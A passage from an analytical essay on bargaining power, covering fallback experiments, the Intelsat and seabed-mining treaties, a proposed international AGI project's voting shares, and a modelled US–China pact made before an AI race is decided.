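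Some pairs played Nash's demand game, in which each player makes a single demand. Others exchanged offers freely until a deadline. An extra pound in a player's fallback raised that player's demand by about 20 pence in the demand game and about 30 pence in the open negotiation. An extra pound in the other player's fallback lowered it by a similar amount. Players responded to fallbacks, but only about half as much as the theory predicts. Moderate changes in the stakes and further rounds of practice did not remove the gap.

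In the 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich changed the design so that participants worked for their fallbacks and a fallback could exceed half of the £10 being bargained over. The 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to their fallback. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player ended up with a fallback of more than £5, so an equal split would leave that player with less money than no deal.

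The table below shows how strongly the agreements responded to the two fallbacks combined, as a percentage of the theoretical prediction.

| | One simultaneous demand | Two minutes of open offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback is above half | 25% | 68% |
| One fallback is above half | 72% | 87% |

Only the 87 per cent figure is statistically compatible with full exploitation of the fallback, because its confidence interval of 72 to 102 per cent includes 100. Equal splits made up 42 per cent of agreements in the open negotiation and 54 per cent in the demand game when neither fallback was above half, but 8 and 5 per cent when one was.

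One explanation is that people care about fairness. Anbarci and Feltovich showed in 2013 that standard models of risk aversion can't explain the weak response, but a simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff can. Another explanation is that 50/50 is a focal point, an answer that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. The difference between the columns favours the second explanation. In the demand game, each player has to guess what the other will ask for, and half is the easiest guess. There is no obvious reason for a dislike of inequality to become weaker when people can exchange offers.

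Werner Güth and colleagues (2001) also found that an exactly equal split has a special appeal. In their ultimatum game, proposers chose between demanding 85 per cent and one alternative. They demanded 85 per cent much less often when the alternative was 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. Someone who merely disliked inequality should find the three alternatives about equally good.

If the equal split is mainly a way to coordinate, it gives the weaker party limited protection, because it restrains a stronger party only when that party would still gain from splitting equally. The face-to-face controllers of 1982 are the main exception, and they may have been reluctant to look greedy. Hoffman and colleagues tested how much such reluctance matters by letting 36 people divide $10 with a stranger who could not refuse, under a procedure that hid each decision even from the experimenters. About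 two thirds gave nothing, and only two people gave half.

### Were the better fallbacks earned?

Working for the fallback seems to have mattered little in Aberdeen. In the demand game with neither fallback above half, agreements responded no more strongly to earned fallbacks than demands had to random ones in 2013. Anbarci and Feltovich warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. Feltovich (2019) made a controlled one in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* Everyone performed the task, but only some people's fallbacks depended on how well they did, while the others' were assigned. According to Anbarci and Feltovich's summary, an earlier version of that study found a small but significant increase in responsiveness when people had earned their fallbacks.

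Players in the 2017 experiment worked for their fallbacks, but the amounts they earned depended largely on hidden luck. One player in each pair got strings that averaged about four letters, and the other got strings of about seven. Both received 15 pence per string, and nobody told them about the difference. The player with the harder task earned more in only 5.5 per cent of the pairs. Rawls's followers could recognise their view of natural talents in this design. If people treat such advantages as entitlements, that would help to predict their bargains, but it would not establish that they deserve the money.

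### Is an outside option only a floor?

In these experiments, the sum of money did not shrink while the players negotiated, and they received their fallbacks only if the talks failed. The results therefore concern disagreement payoffs and do not show whether an outside option acts only as a floor.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Two players took turns making offers over £7, and the money shrank by a tenth with each round of delay. The second player could refuse an offer and leave with an outside option worth nothing, £2 or £4. The table shows what that player should get if the outside option only sets a floor on their share, and what they should get if the two players split the difference.

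| Outside option | Share if it is only a floor | Share if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.32 | £3.50 |
| £2 | £3.32 | £4.50 |
| £4 | £4.00 | £5.50 |

The agreements fitted the floor much better. A £2 option did little to raise the share of the player who held it, while a £4 option brought that player a share close to £4.

However, the equal-split norm would lead to almost the same outcomes. Two people who like to divide things equally will settle on £3.50 whether the outside option is nothing or £2, and will move to £4 only because the second player would otherwise leave. The experiment is strong evidence against splitting the difference in this setting, but weaker evidence that the players reasoned as the theory says.

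The Aberdeen results help to separate the two explanations. If people always split equally unless someone would walk away, the weaker player's fallback should never matter. Yet across all agreements in the open negotiation, an extra pound in a player's own fallback raised their share by about 27 pence, and an extra pound in the other player's fallback lowered it by about 33 pence. People seem to respond to a modest fallback when it is what they get if talks fail, and much less when it is only a reason to leave. This compares different experiments, so it is suggestive at best.

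The laboratory evidence fits the earlier calculations, in which country A gets a share near 60 if going alone ends the talks and closer to 75 if it can build while it negotiates. B is unlikely to get an equal split in either case.

### From students to states

B's prospects look better if A's lead is smaller. Suppose building alone would give A 40 units and leave B with 10. The theory predicts a 65/35 split. A would get only about 60 if the two countries responded to their fallbacks as weakly as the Aberdeen students did in open negotiation, and about 54 if they responded as weakly as the students did in the demand game. An equality norm could then give B five to eleven units more than the theory predicts.

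These figures may not carry over to a negotiation over lasting political power. The participants gave up a few pounds of their own money, and the finding that moderate changes in stakes make little difference doesn't tell us much about stakes that large. A diplomat also answers to a government, which may punish concessions that a student could make freely. On the other hand, treaties are public, and the secret divisions of $10 suggest that people are more generous when others can judge them. This effect depends on who is judging, though, because voters at home may admire a hard bargain.

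An equal split of £10 is also much easier to identify than an equal split of influence over AI. A could sincerely argue for equal shares per country, and B, if it had more people, could just as sincerely argue for equal shares per person, so a norm of equal division might not help them coordinate.

The participants also knew exactly what each side would get without a deal, which A and B would have to estimate. George Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) had pairs of students negotiate a settlement after reading the same 27 pages of testimony about an accident. If they failed to settle, a judge's award of $30,560 applied, but they were not told the amount. McAdams reports that students playing the plaintiff predicted an award $14,527 higher, on average, than students playing the defendant. Countries with a similar bias could easily miss a deal that would benefit both. If A expected 75 units from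 going alone and B expected to keep 30, no division of the 100 units would satisfy both, although their true fallbacks of 60 and 10 leave a surplus of 30.

With more than two parties, a better fallback can lower a party's payoff. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, show that this can happen in their model under majority rule, because a proposer who needs only some of the votes will look for partners who will accept less. If the agreement needs everyone's consent, a better fallback always raises the payoff in their model. Majority rule would therefore help weaker states in a body that could bind its members. But if an outvoted country can still build AI alone, the others need its consent in practice, so the unanimity result applies.

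Perhaps the most important limit is that none of these bargainers could choose how badly a failure to agree would hurt the other side. The experimenters assigned the fallbacks, or the participants earned them by working on their own. The results therefore show how people use an advantage they already have, but not whether they would create one by threatening harm, or how the other side would respond.

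## Satellites and seabed minerals: treaties with a state that can act alone

In the laboratory, the experimenters set how much each side would lose if bargaining failed. Governments can change these losses themselves by going ahead with a project while others are still deciding whether to join. The United States was able to do this with communications satellites in the 1960s, and is now trying to do it with minerals on the deep ocean floor.

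### Go-it-alone power

Political scientists usually explain voluntary cooperation between states by arguing that every member gains from it. Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some members are worse off than before the arrangement existed, but stay in because the winners would carry on without them. He called the winners' ability to do so go-it-alone power.

His main cases were European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988, before Mexico was involved. Mexico could then join them or stay outside, but it could not return to the old situation, in which the United States and Canada gave each other no special access.

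The same thing happens to country B in the earlier 75/25 bargain if A and B each held 40 units of influence before anyone built an advanced AI system. B accepts 25 because its fallback has dropped to 10, and ends up 15 units worse off than before A started building.

A doesn't have to threaten B, because it would rather build alone and have 60 than keep its original 40. If building alone gave A only 30, A could still announce that it was going ahead, but B would have little reason to believe it. Failed talks would then leave both countries at 40, and the split would be 50/50. Go-it-alone power therefore requires that A would gain from acting without B, as well as being able to do so. The 40 that B had before may differ from its no-interaction baseline, since the two countries may already have been trading.

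Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, similarly argued that in global communications, states mostly disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, that their relative power determined the choice, and that the rules changed when new technology changed the balance of power. Earlier research on international institutions had concentrated on market failure, where all states could do better but need better information or monitoring to get there.

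States did not develop common rules for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from space. Power in both areas was very unequal, states disagreed about basic principles, and the stronger ones did as they pleased. States did agree on rules for the radio spectrum and for telephone links, where none could settle matters alone, because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other and an international call needs equipment at both ends.

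### Sixty-one per cent

By 1964, the United States had the technology and money to launch a communications satellite system alone. Two years earlier, Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before there was any treaty. It also reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough.

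The treaty that founded Intelsat, the organisation that would own the satellites, opened for signature in August 1964. Britain later published it as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). An annex lists 19 countries, each with a percentage that set its share of the costs, its share of ownership and its number of votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. Every other country had less than 3 per cent.

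The negotiators based these shares on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. One vote per country would have given the United States about 5 per cent.

Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone once there was a quorum. For 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, the main budgets and the launches, it needed at least 12.5 votes from others. Canada, Australia and Japan, which had joined the negotiations at American insistence, together held 8.5 votes, so the United States needed some European support at first. But if the committee had not agreed within 60 days on certain decisions about building the first global system, the requirement fell to 8.5, which those three countries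 could supply. A quorum also required 8.5 votes besides the American ones, so the Europeans couldn't stop the committee's work by staying away.

The treaty also protected the American majority against newcomers. The newcomers' original shares could total at most 17 per cent, and all the founders' shares would shrink by the same proportion to make room for them. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent.

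If these votes were the units of influence in the earlier example, a 61/39 split would mean that the American fallback was worth 22 units more than everyone else's combined. However, the United States had to pay 61 per cent of the costs, so its votes were not simply a gain from bargaining. Its share of the influence was also well above 61 per cent, because 61 votes out of 100 gave it almost complete control of ordinary business.

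### Why the United States wanted partners

A satellite system with no foreign ground stations would have been little use for international calls. Other countries had to build these stations or let Americans build them. The United States also needed radio frequencies for use in space, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated them.

The American government had political reasons too. It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. According to Forethought, officials also expected that if they did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a private system serving mainly rich countries. A purely American system was technically possible but would not have achieved what the government wanted. Gleason later testified for the US government that another reason was to spread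 the project's risks across many telephone operators.

According to the University of Otago's description of his research, the historian Hugh Slotten found that European countries resisted at first because they already had undersea cables linking them to their colonies and former colonies. Gruber's idea fits this part of the story fairly well. The American government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables wherever either would work. A transatlantic cable needs an owner at each end, so this made the Europeans' existing position less valuable. They could stay out of Intelsat, but they couldn't count on expanding the cable network as before.

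The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and got two main concessions. The United States accepted the special majorities and promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would do better in a later negotiation. American negotiators wanted the interim arrangements to last as long as possible.

### The permanent agreement

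Negotiations began in 1969, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) came into force in February 1973. It tied each member's ownership to its actual use of the satellites. Votes on the board of governors also followed use, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them, and the other governors shared any votes above that limit equally. The limit did not apply to ownership, so the United States could own and pay for half of the system while casting 40 per cent of the votes.

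If the board was not unanimous, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer decide anything important alone, and it needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision. Comsat also lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

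The American share of ownership had already fallen to about 52 per cent by 1972 as new members joined, but this doesn't explain the cap on votes. Nor does the legal position if the talks had failed, since the interim treaty was to stay in force until a permanent one replaced it, and a stalemate would have preserved the American majority. According to the UN's copy of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, the new agreement needed approval from two thirds of the existing members, and these had to hold at least two thirds of the shares. The members other than the United States held less than half, so the United States could also have blocked the agreement.

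One possible explanation is that European countries were becoming able to act without the United States. France and Germany were developing a satellite called Symphonie, partly to strengthen their position in the talks. But when the negotiators agreed the text in 1971, Symphonie had not flown, and Europe had no rocket that could launch it. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975 on condition that nobody used them commercially. The Europeans therefore got better terms while the United States still controlled their access to orbit. They may have benefited from the expectation that this control wouldn't last.

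The other members could also leave on three months' notice, and a majority in a system they were abandoning would have served neither the telephone business nor American diplomacy. The United States had also already made the early choices it cared about most, including the use of geostationary satellites, whose cheaper ground stations suited developing countries. Forethought concludes that the United States was willing to give up later influence in return for speed and control at the start.

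Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributed the system's development to the interplay of technology and politics, which seems to fit the evidence better than relative power alone. Formal votes also did not fully show who benefited. In 1972, American firms still received 92 per cent of Intelsat's spending because they were far ahead of their competitors.

### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

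Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 2025 report defines AGI as AI that can match the best human experts at nearly all economically valuable mental work. The report argues that Intelsat shows how a leading state can gain from sharing control of an important technology, but doesn't suggest specific shares.

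Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a specific division of equity, while warning that many of the details are probably wrong. The United States would get 52 per cent. Eight other founders would share 15 per cent: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

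The reasons given for the American share are close to an argument from the disagreement point. The United States dominates AI, and without an international project it would most likely dominate AGI too, whether through the government or private companies. So a proposal without an American majority would probably not be feasible. The other founders are in the project because they already share intelligence with the United States or supply essential parts of the chip industry.

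The table compares the voting rules.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Basis for votes | Forecast telephone traffic | Use of the satellites | Equity |
| Requirement for major decisions | 12.5 votes besides the American ones | Two thirds of votes and four governors, or all but three governors | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders |
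| Could the United States block a major decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it seems to. If shares without votes don't count towards the total, and other countries have not yet bought any of the 23 per cent, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would pass the two-thirds threshold alone until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. The main check in the voting rules would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders consent. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this requirement, which would need to be restored to put a real limit on American control.

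The proposal also considers how other countries could persuade the United States to share control. They could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme. Forethought suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the project would require so little of the United States. This is plausible, but it also implies that weak threats will win only a small concession.

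Forethought worries that the United States might take over the project's data centres once AGI exists. The proposal therefore puts half of the computing power in other founding countries, gives every founder access to kill switches and, if technically feasible, divides the encrypted model among the founders. These measures matter more to the bargain than a few extra votes would, because they are meant to reduce what the United States could gain by breaking the agreement. Without them, its partners' votes might give them little influence.

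For countries outside the founding group, the project would look much like Gruber's cases. A country would lose all AI-related trade if it trained frontier models without permission or committed aggression against members. Brazil, for example, could no longer both buy foreign AI products and remain free to train any model it liked. It might accept the terms and still be worse off than before the project, though perhaps better off than if the United States built AGI alone.

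### The common heritage of mankind

Deep seabed negotiators started from a much more ambitious principle than Intelsat's founders, who never claimed that every country had an equal right to the satellites. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that such resources should belong to all humanity.

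The General Assembly adopted the idea in December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Its declaration called the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the resources there, the "common heritage of mankind". No state could claim sovereignty over the area, and mining was to benefit everyone, with particular regard for developing countries. This was a normative baseline in the sense used earlier, because a country's ability to mine was not supposed to give it a greater claim to the minerals.

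The United States voted for the declaration, but governments disagreed about what it allowed before there was a treaty. Many developing countries held that nobody could mine until states had agreed on an international system. The United States held that mining remained a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Both sides had accepted the same principle, but with different disagreement points. In 1980, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets American companies apply for permission to mine in international waters. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union soon passed similar laws.

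The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions, turned the principle into detailed rules. It created an International Seabed Authority and a mining company, the Enterprise, for the Authority to run. A private miner had to identify two sites of similar value and leave one for the Enterprise or developing countries. It might also have to sell its technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms. The convention limited seabed production to protect mines on land, and charged miners an annual fee of $1 million that began before they had earned anything.

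The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. Other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. By November 1993, the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to come into force, almost all from developing countries. The Authority was about to begin work without most of the states that could pay for it or carry out the mining.

### The rewritten terms of 1994

Talks under the UN Secretary-General, which had begun in 1990, produced a new agreement in July 1994. It kept the common heritage principle, the Authority and the reserved sites. But it removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the $1 million fee, and it freed governments from having to finance the Enterprise's first mine. New voting rules let small groups of major consumers or investors block decisions in the Authority's Council. The agreement also guaranteed a Council seat to the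 state with the largest economy, the United States, if it joined.

This looks like a clear case of powerful states rejecting a fair starting point and getting the terms they wanted. Krasner's theory would predict roughly this result, and Gruber's may help explain why developing countries accepted it. They preferred the 1982 terms, but a convention without the industrial states would have brought them little money.

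However, hardly anyone could have profited from mining unilaterally in 1994. Metal prices had been disappointing, and the companies that explored the seabed in the 1970s had not started commercial production. The industrial states' leverage came mainly from refusing to join, not from a credible plan to mine. Refusal is a different kind of power, because a country that would gain nothing by mining can still withhold its contributions and its recognition of the Authority.

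Other changes pushed in the same direction. The Cold War had ended, and many governments had become less attached to central planning and more interested in foreign investment. Developing countries also wanted the major powers to accept the rest of the convention, which covers shipping, fishing and coastal waters. These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict more market-friendly rules around 1994.

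The concessions also failed to bring in the United States, the country they were most clearly designed to attract. It signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved either that agreement or the convention. Bargaining models usually treat a state as a single party that accepts any deal better than its fallback. American negotiators could get better terms by pointing to opposition at home, but they couldn't guarantee that the opponents would accept those terms.

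### The executive order of April 2025

In 2025, more than thirty years after the first agreement on the seabed, the Authority had rules for exploration but still no complete rules for commercial mining. Nauru had sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm. In 2021, Nauru invoked a provision of the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules, but the Authority missed the deadline.

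On 24 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up American permits for seabed mining, including permits for international waters under the 1980 act. Within days, an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for one. China and the head of the International Seabed Authority objected that mining outside the Authority's system would violate international law. The United States held that the convention could not bind a country that had never joined it. The order also asked officials to study whether the United States could share the benefits of such mining with other countries. The idea of common heritage had therefore not disappeared completely, but the United States would now set the terms of any sharing.

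*NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported in June that a second company had passed an early test in its application to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to explore the Pacific seabed. NOAA then certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September. They argue that NOAA unlawfully withheld the relevant documents from the public, including studies of environmental effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

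On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Its shares rose 13 per cent that morning. Later that month, the US government awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration in American waters. A private company had bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). These leases don't test the common heritage principle, which applies only beyond national jurisdiction.

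An American permit to mine in international waters would test the convention, though the permit may be worth less than the minerals it covers. The convention bars member states from recognising rights to minerals taken outside the Authority's system, so a miner might struggle to find foreign buyers, ships, insurance or processing plants. Suppose the United States and the other states could share 100 units of benefit from the seabed, the others would get nothing if talks failed, and talks could continue while the United States mined. If mining without an agreement were worth 60 units to the United States, an equal split of the remaining 40 would give it 80 in total. If other states' refusal to recognise its rights cut this fallback to 20, an equal split of the remaining 80 would give it 60.

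The common heritage principle can therefore affect the bargain even if the United States rejects the principle, because other states' belief in it can make going alone less profitable. The size of this effect depends on whether those states are willing to lose money by refusing the minerals.

### What the partners could withhold

If the ability to act alone determined the terms, the terms should have favoured the United States most when that ability was greatest. The 1964 treaty fits this prediction, but the later changes fit it less well. The United States accepted a cap on its Intelsat votes while it still controlled Europe's access to orbit, and it won better seabed terms when unilateral mining was hardly worthwhile.

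The results make more sense in light of what each side could withhold. Intelsat's members could withhold ground stations, traffic and political support, and an American satellite system was worth much less without them. In the seabed talks, developing countries had a majority of the votes but little that the industrial states urgently needed, whereas the industrial states could withhold money and make the Authority irrelevant. The ability to withhold such things is also a form of power, as Krasner could reasonably reply, but it means that having the technology to act alone is a poor measure of a state's bargaining position.

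Advanced AI has features of both cases. The United States could use a finished system at home without foreign ground stations, so its partners could withhold less from it than Intelsat's members could. But it depends on other countries to build the system, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips. Those countries' leverage may shrink once the United States has enough chips or AI helps it replace foreign suppliers.

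That would make the timing of Intelsat a poor model for the allies. In 1964, the Europeans could accept weak terms and renegotiate later because they expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought's draft treaty would likewise postpone a permanent settlement until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. If the American lead grew in the meantime, the allies would negotiate the permanent terms from a weaker position than they have now. They therefore have good reason to insist on the most important protections in the first treaty.

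## A US–China pact made before the winner of the AI race is known

In the satellite talks of 1964, everyone knew which country was ahead. Governments that negotiate over AI may not know who will be ahead when the technology matures, and some writers think this gives them a chance to agree on fairer terms. A country that might lose the race has a selfish reason to want the loser treated well. But if both sides can estimate who is likely to win, the favourite can use its odds to get a better deal.

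### A race between two value systems

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two groups racing to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. The winner imposes its values on the whole future. Each group's payoff is 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so a group with an even chance has an expected payoff of 50 without an agreement. This disagreement point is the random dictator from the work on moral uncertainty, except that here the lottery would really take place.

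Both groups can do better than 50 because they care about somewhat different things. If the ecologists value large animals and a diversity of species more than the number of insects, the welfarists can remove a lot of suffering without taking away much that the ecologists value. Tomasik represents this with the frontier y = 100 − x²/100, where x is the welfarists' payoff and y the ecologists'. Giving the welfarists 50 leaves the ecologists with 75.

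At even odds, the Nash solution maximises (x − 50)(50 − x²/100). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3x² − 100x − 5,000 = 0, so the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance of winning, the disagreement point moves to (20, 80) and the solution to about (33, 89). Both groups still gain from the deal, but the 30-percentage-point fall in the welfarists' odds reduces what they get from it by about 27 points.

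Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even if this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. On his account, a group's odds of winning depend roughly on its money, technology and political support, and on how much these are likely to grow.

A party's leverage also depends on what it can offer the other. Suppose one party wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and the first is twice as likely to win. If the second party can make staples that hold paperclips inside them, it can offer to do so in return for more than the third of the resources that would seem natural given its odds.

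Some parties would also rather race than compromise. If a party's payoff grows with the square of its resources, half the resources are worth only a quarter as much to it as all of them, so it prefers a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare.

### Why the odds set the terms

Tomasik cites a theory of war to support the link between each side's odds of winning and the terms it can get. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight when war is so destructive. Two states that both know how a war would probably end should be able to agree on a division that reflects the likely outcome and avoid the losses of fighting.

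Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a simple version of the model. Two states dispute a territory worth 1. The first would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to the first state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. If p is 0.8 and d is 0.1, both prefer peace as long as the first state gets between 72 and 82 per cent of the territory. If p falls to 0.3, the range becomes 27 to 37 per cent.

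The odds of winning don't always matter in this model. If the first state already holds 75 per cent of the territory and would win with probability 0.8, neither state would gain by fighting, so neither can credibly demand a change. An AI race may have no such stable status quo, because current shares of power won't last if one country is going to win.

Fearon gives three reasons why states might nevertheless fight. They may have private information and an incentive to bluff, the thing they dispute may be hard to divide, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Powell argues that the second reason is a form of the third, because states could hold a lottery for an indivisible prize if they could trust each other to respect the result. In each of the commitment problems he examines, large and rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down, and advanced AI might produce such a shift.

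### Should the builders get a larger say?

Fearon's argument concerns what states would accept. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered what the builders of a superintelligent AI ought to do with it. He proposed that the AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else.

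One of Yudkowsky's arguments resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. Suppose you are advising a programmer about whose wishes the AI should follow, and the programmer will delete your name from your advice before reading it. Even if you want to own the world, you can't recommend yourself, so you have to recommend a general rule. Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial instructions. If the builders get no special privileges, people have less to gain from becoming one of them.

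This differs from majority rule because, in the essay, a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. He also did not think the builders could avoid having influence, since they would still choose the method for working out what people want. He was revising the theory as he wrote, and he called the essay obsolete in its own text.

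Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the collective volition proposal discounts the politics that would come before the AI. This criticism seems right when the proposal is applied between states. It describes what conscientious programmers should do with their power, but not why a government that paid for the race would let them do it.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, take a position between these two. They write that superintelligence could concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands, or reshuffle them so that a country's present position does little to predict its future one. They recommend enough continuity to keep both changes from being unnecessarily large. Continuity also helps maintain the order and stable institutions that people need to make deals while the outcome is still uncertain.

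On this view, existing power should get some weight, but winning the race should not bring control of everything. The view still favours those who are already powerful. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone randomly swapped places, people who are now poor would gain on average. They reply that people who favour redistribution usually want to reduce inequality rather than have a few poor people change places with the rich.

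They also want everyone to benefit. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a catastrophe, so fairness requires that she share the gains if things go well. A rich enough state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1 per cent of its income. Whether the state gave anything would then matter much more than whether it gave 1 or 10 per cent.

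### Ten thousand units or one

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the idea of an early bargain to the United States and China. In its example, the two countries each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will keep 1. The countries can instead agree beforehand to take 5,000 each.

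Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so its payoff is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Going from 10 units to 100 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner of the race gets 10,000 units, for a payoff of 4, and the loser gets 1 unit, for a payoff of 0. If the United States wins with probability p, its expected payoff from racing is 4p, the same as having 10⁴ᵖ units for certain. At even odds this is 100 units, one fiftieth of what it would get from an even split.

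An even split gives each country a payoff of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. Racing gives the United States an expected payoff of 4p, where p is its chance of winning, so it prefers the even split when p is below about 92 per cent. China prefers the even split when p is above about 8 per cent. Some deal is still possible outside these limits, but it has to favour the likely winner.

This gives normative baselines a much better chance than they had in the earlier bargain between countries A and B. The United States and China each start with 10 units, so an even split is one way to respect the continuity that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. A split by population would give China about four fifths, because it has roughly four times as many people. The United States would still prefer this split to racing unless its chance of winning were above about 83 per cent.

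The countries don't need to agree about the odds, either. Even if each were 90 per cent sure of winning, each would value the race at about 3,980 units and still prefer the pact's 5,000. A much smaller disagreement was enough to threaten a settlement in the earlier experiment with student plaintiffs and defendants.

These results depend on how strongly the two governments dislike risk. If the payoff were the square root of resources, the race at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units to each government, and both would accept an even split only if the American chance of winning was between about 30 and 70 per cent. If the payoff were simply the number of units, they would gain almost nothing from a deal.

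Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. This is plausible for ordinary citizens, but less obviously true of political leaders, who have often taken large risks for power, or of governments that regard second place as a disaster even if it leaves them very rich.

### What the odds do to an early deal

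*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, goes further and suggests that deals made under shared ignorance tend to "reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". One can test this by working out what two self-interested countries would agree to in the model.

At even odds, the Nash solution gives each country half. But suppose the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Its payoff from racing is 3.6 and China's is 0.4, so if the United States gets x units, the Nash solution maximises

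(log₁₀ x − 3.6)(log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 0.4).

The maximum gives the favourite about 8,850 units, or 88 per cent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 85 per cent. The table shows how the terms change with the odds. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives what the race is worth to it.

| American chance of winning | Surplus in units | Least the US would accept | US share if the surplus is divided equally | US share under the Nash solution |
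|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 8,409 | 16% | 58% | 78% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 40% | 70% | 88% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 63% | 82% | 94% |
| 99% | 879 | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Under the Nash solution, the countries avoid the risk of the race, but each country's share of the prize is almost the same as its chance of winning, as Fearon's theory would predict. The result is similar when the payoff is a square root instead of a logarithm. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning then gets between 91 and 92 per cent of the prize.

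The United States, as the favourite, does so well because China badly needs a deal. When the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth only 2.5 units to China, while the deal is worth about 1,150, over 450 times as much. The deal roughly doubles the value of the United States' position. Nash's rule weighs proportional changes in gains, which works against China as it did against Luke.

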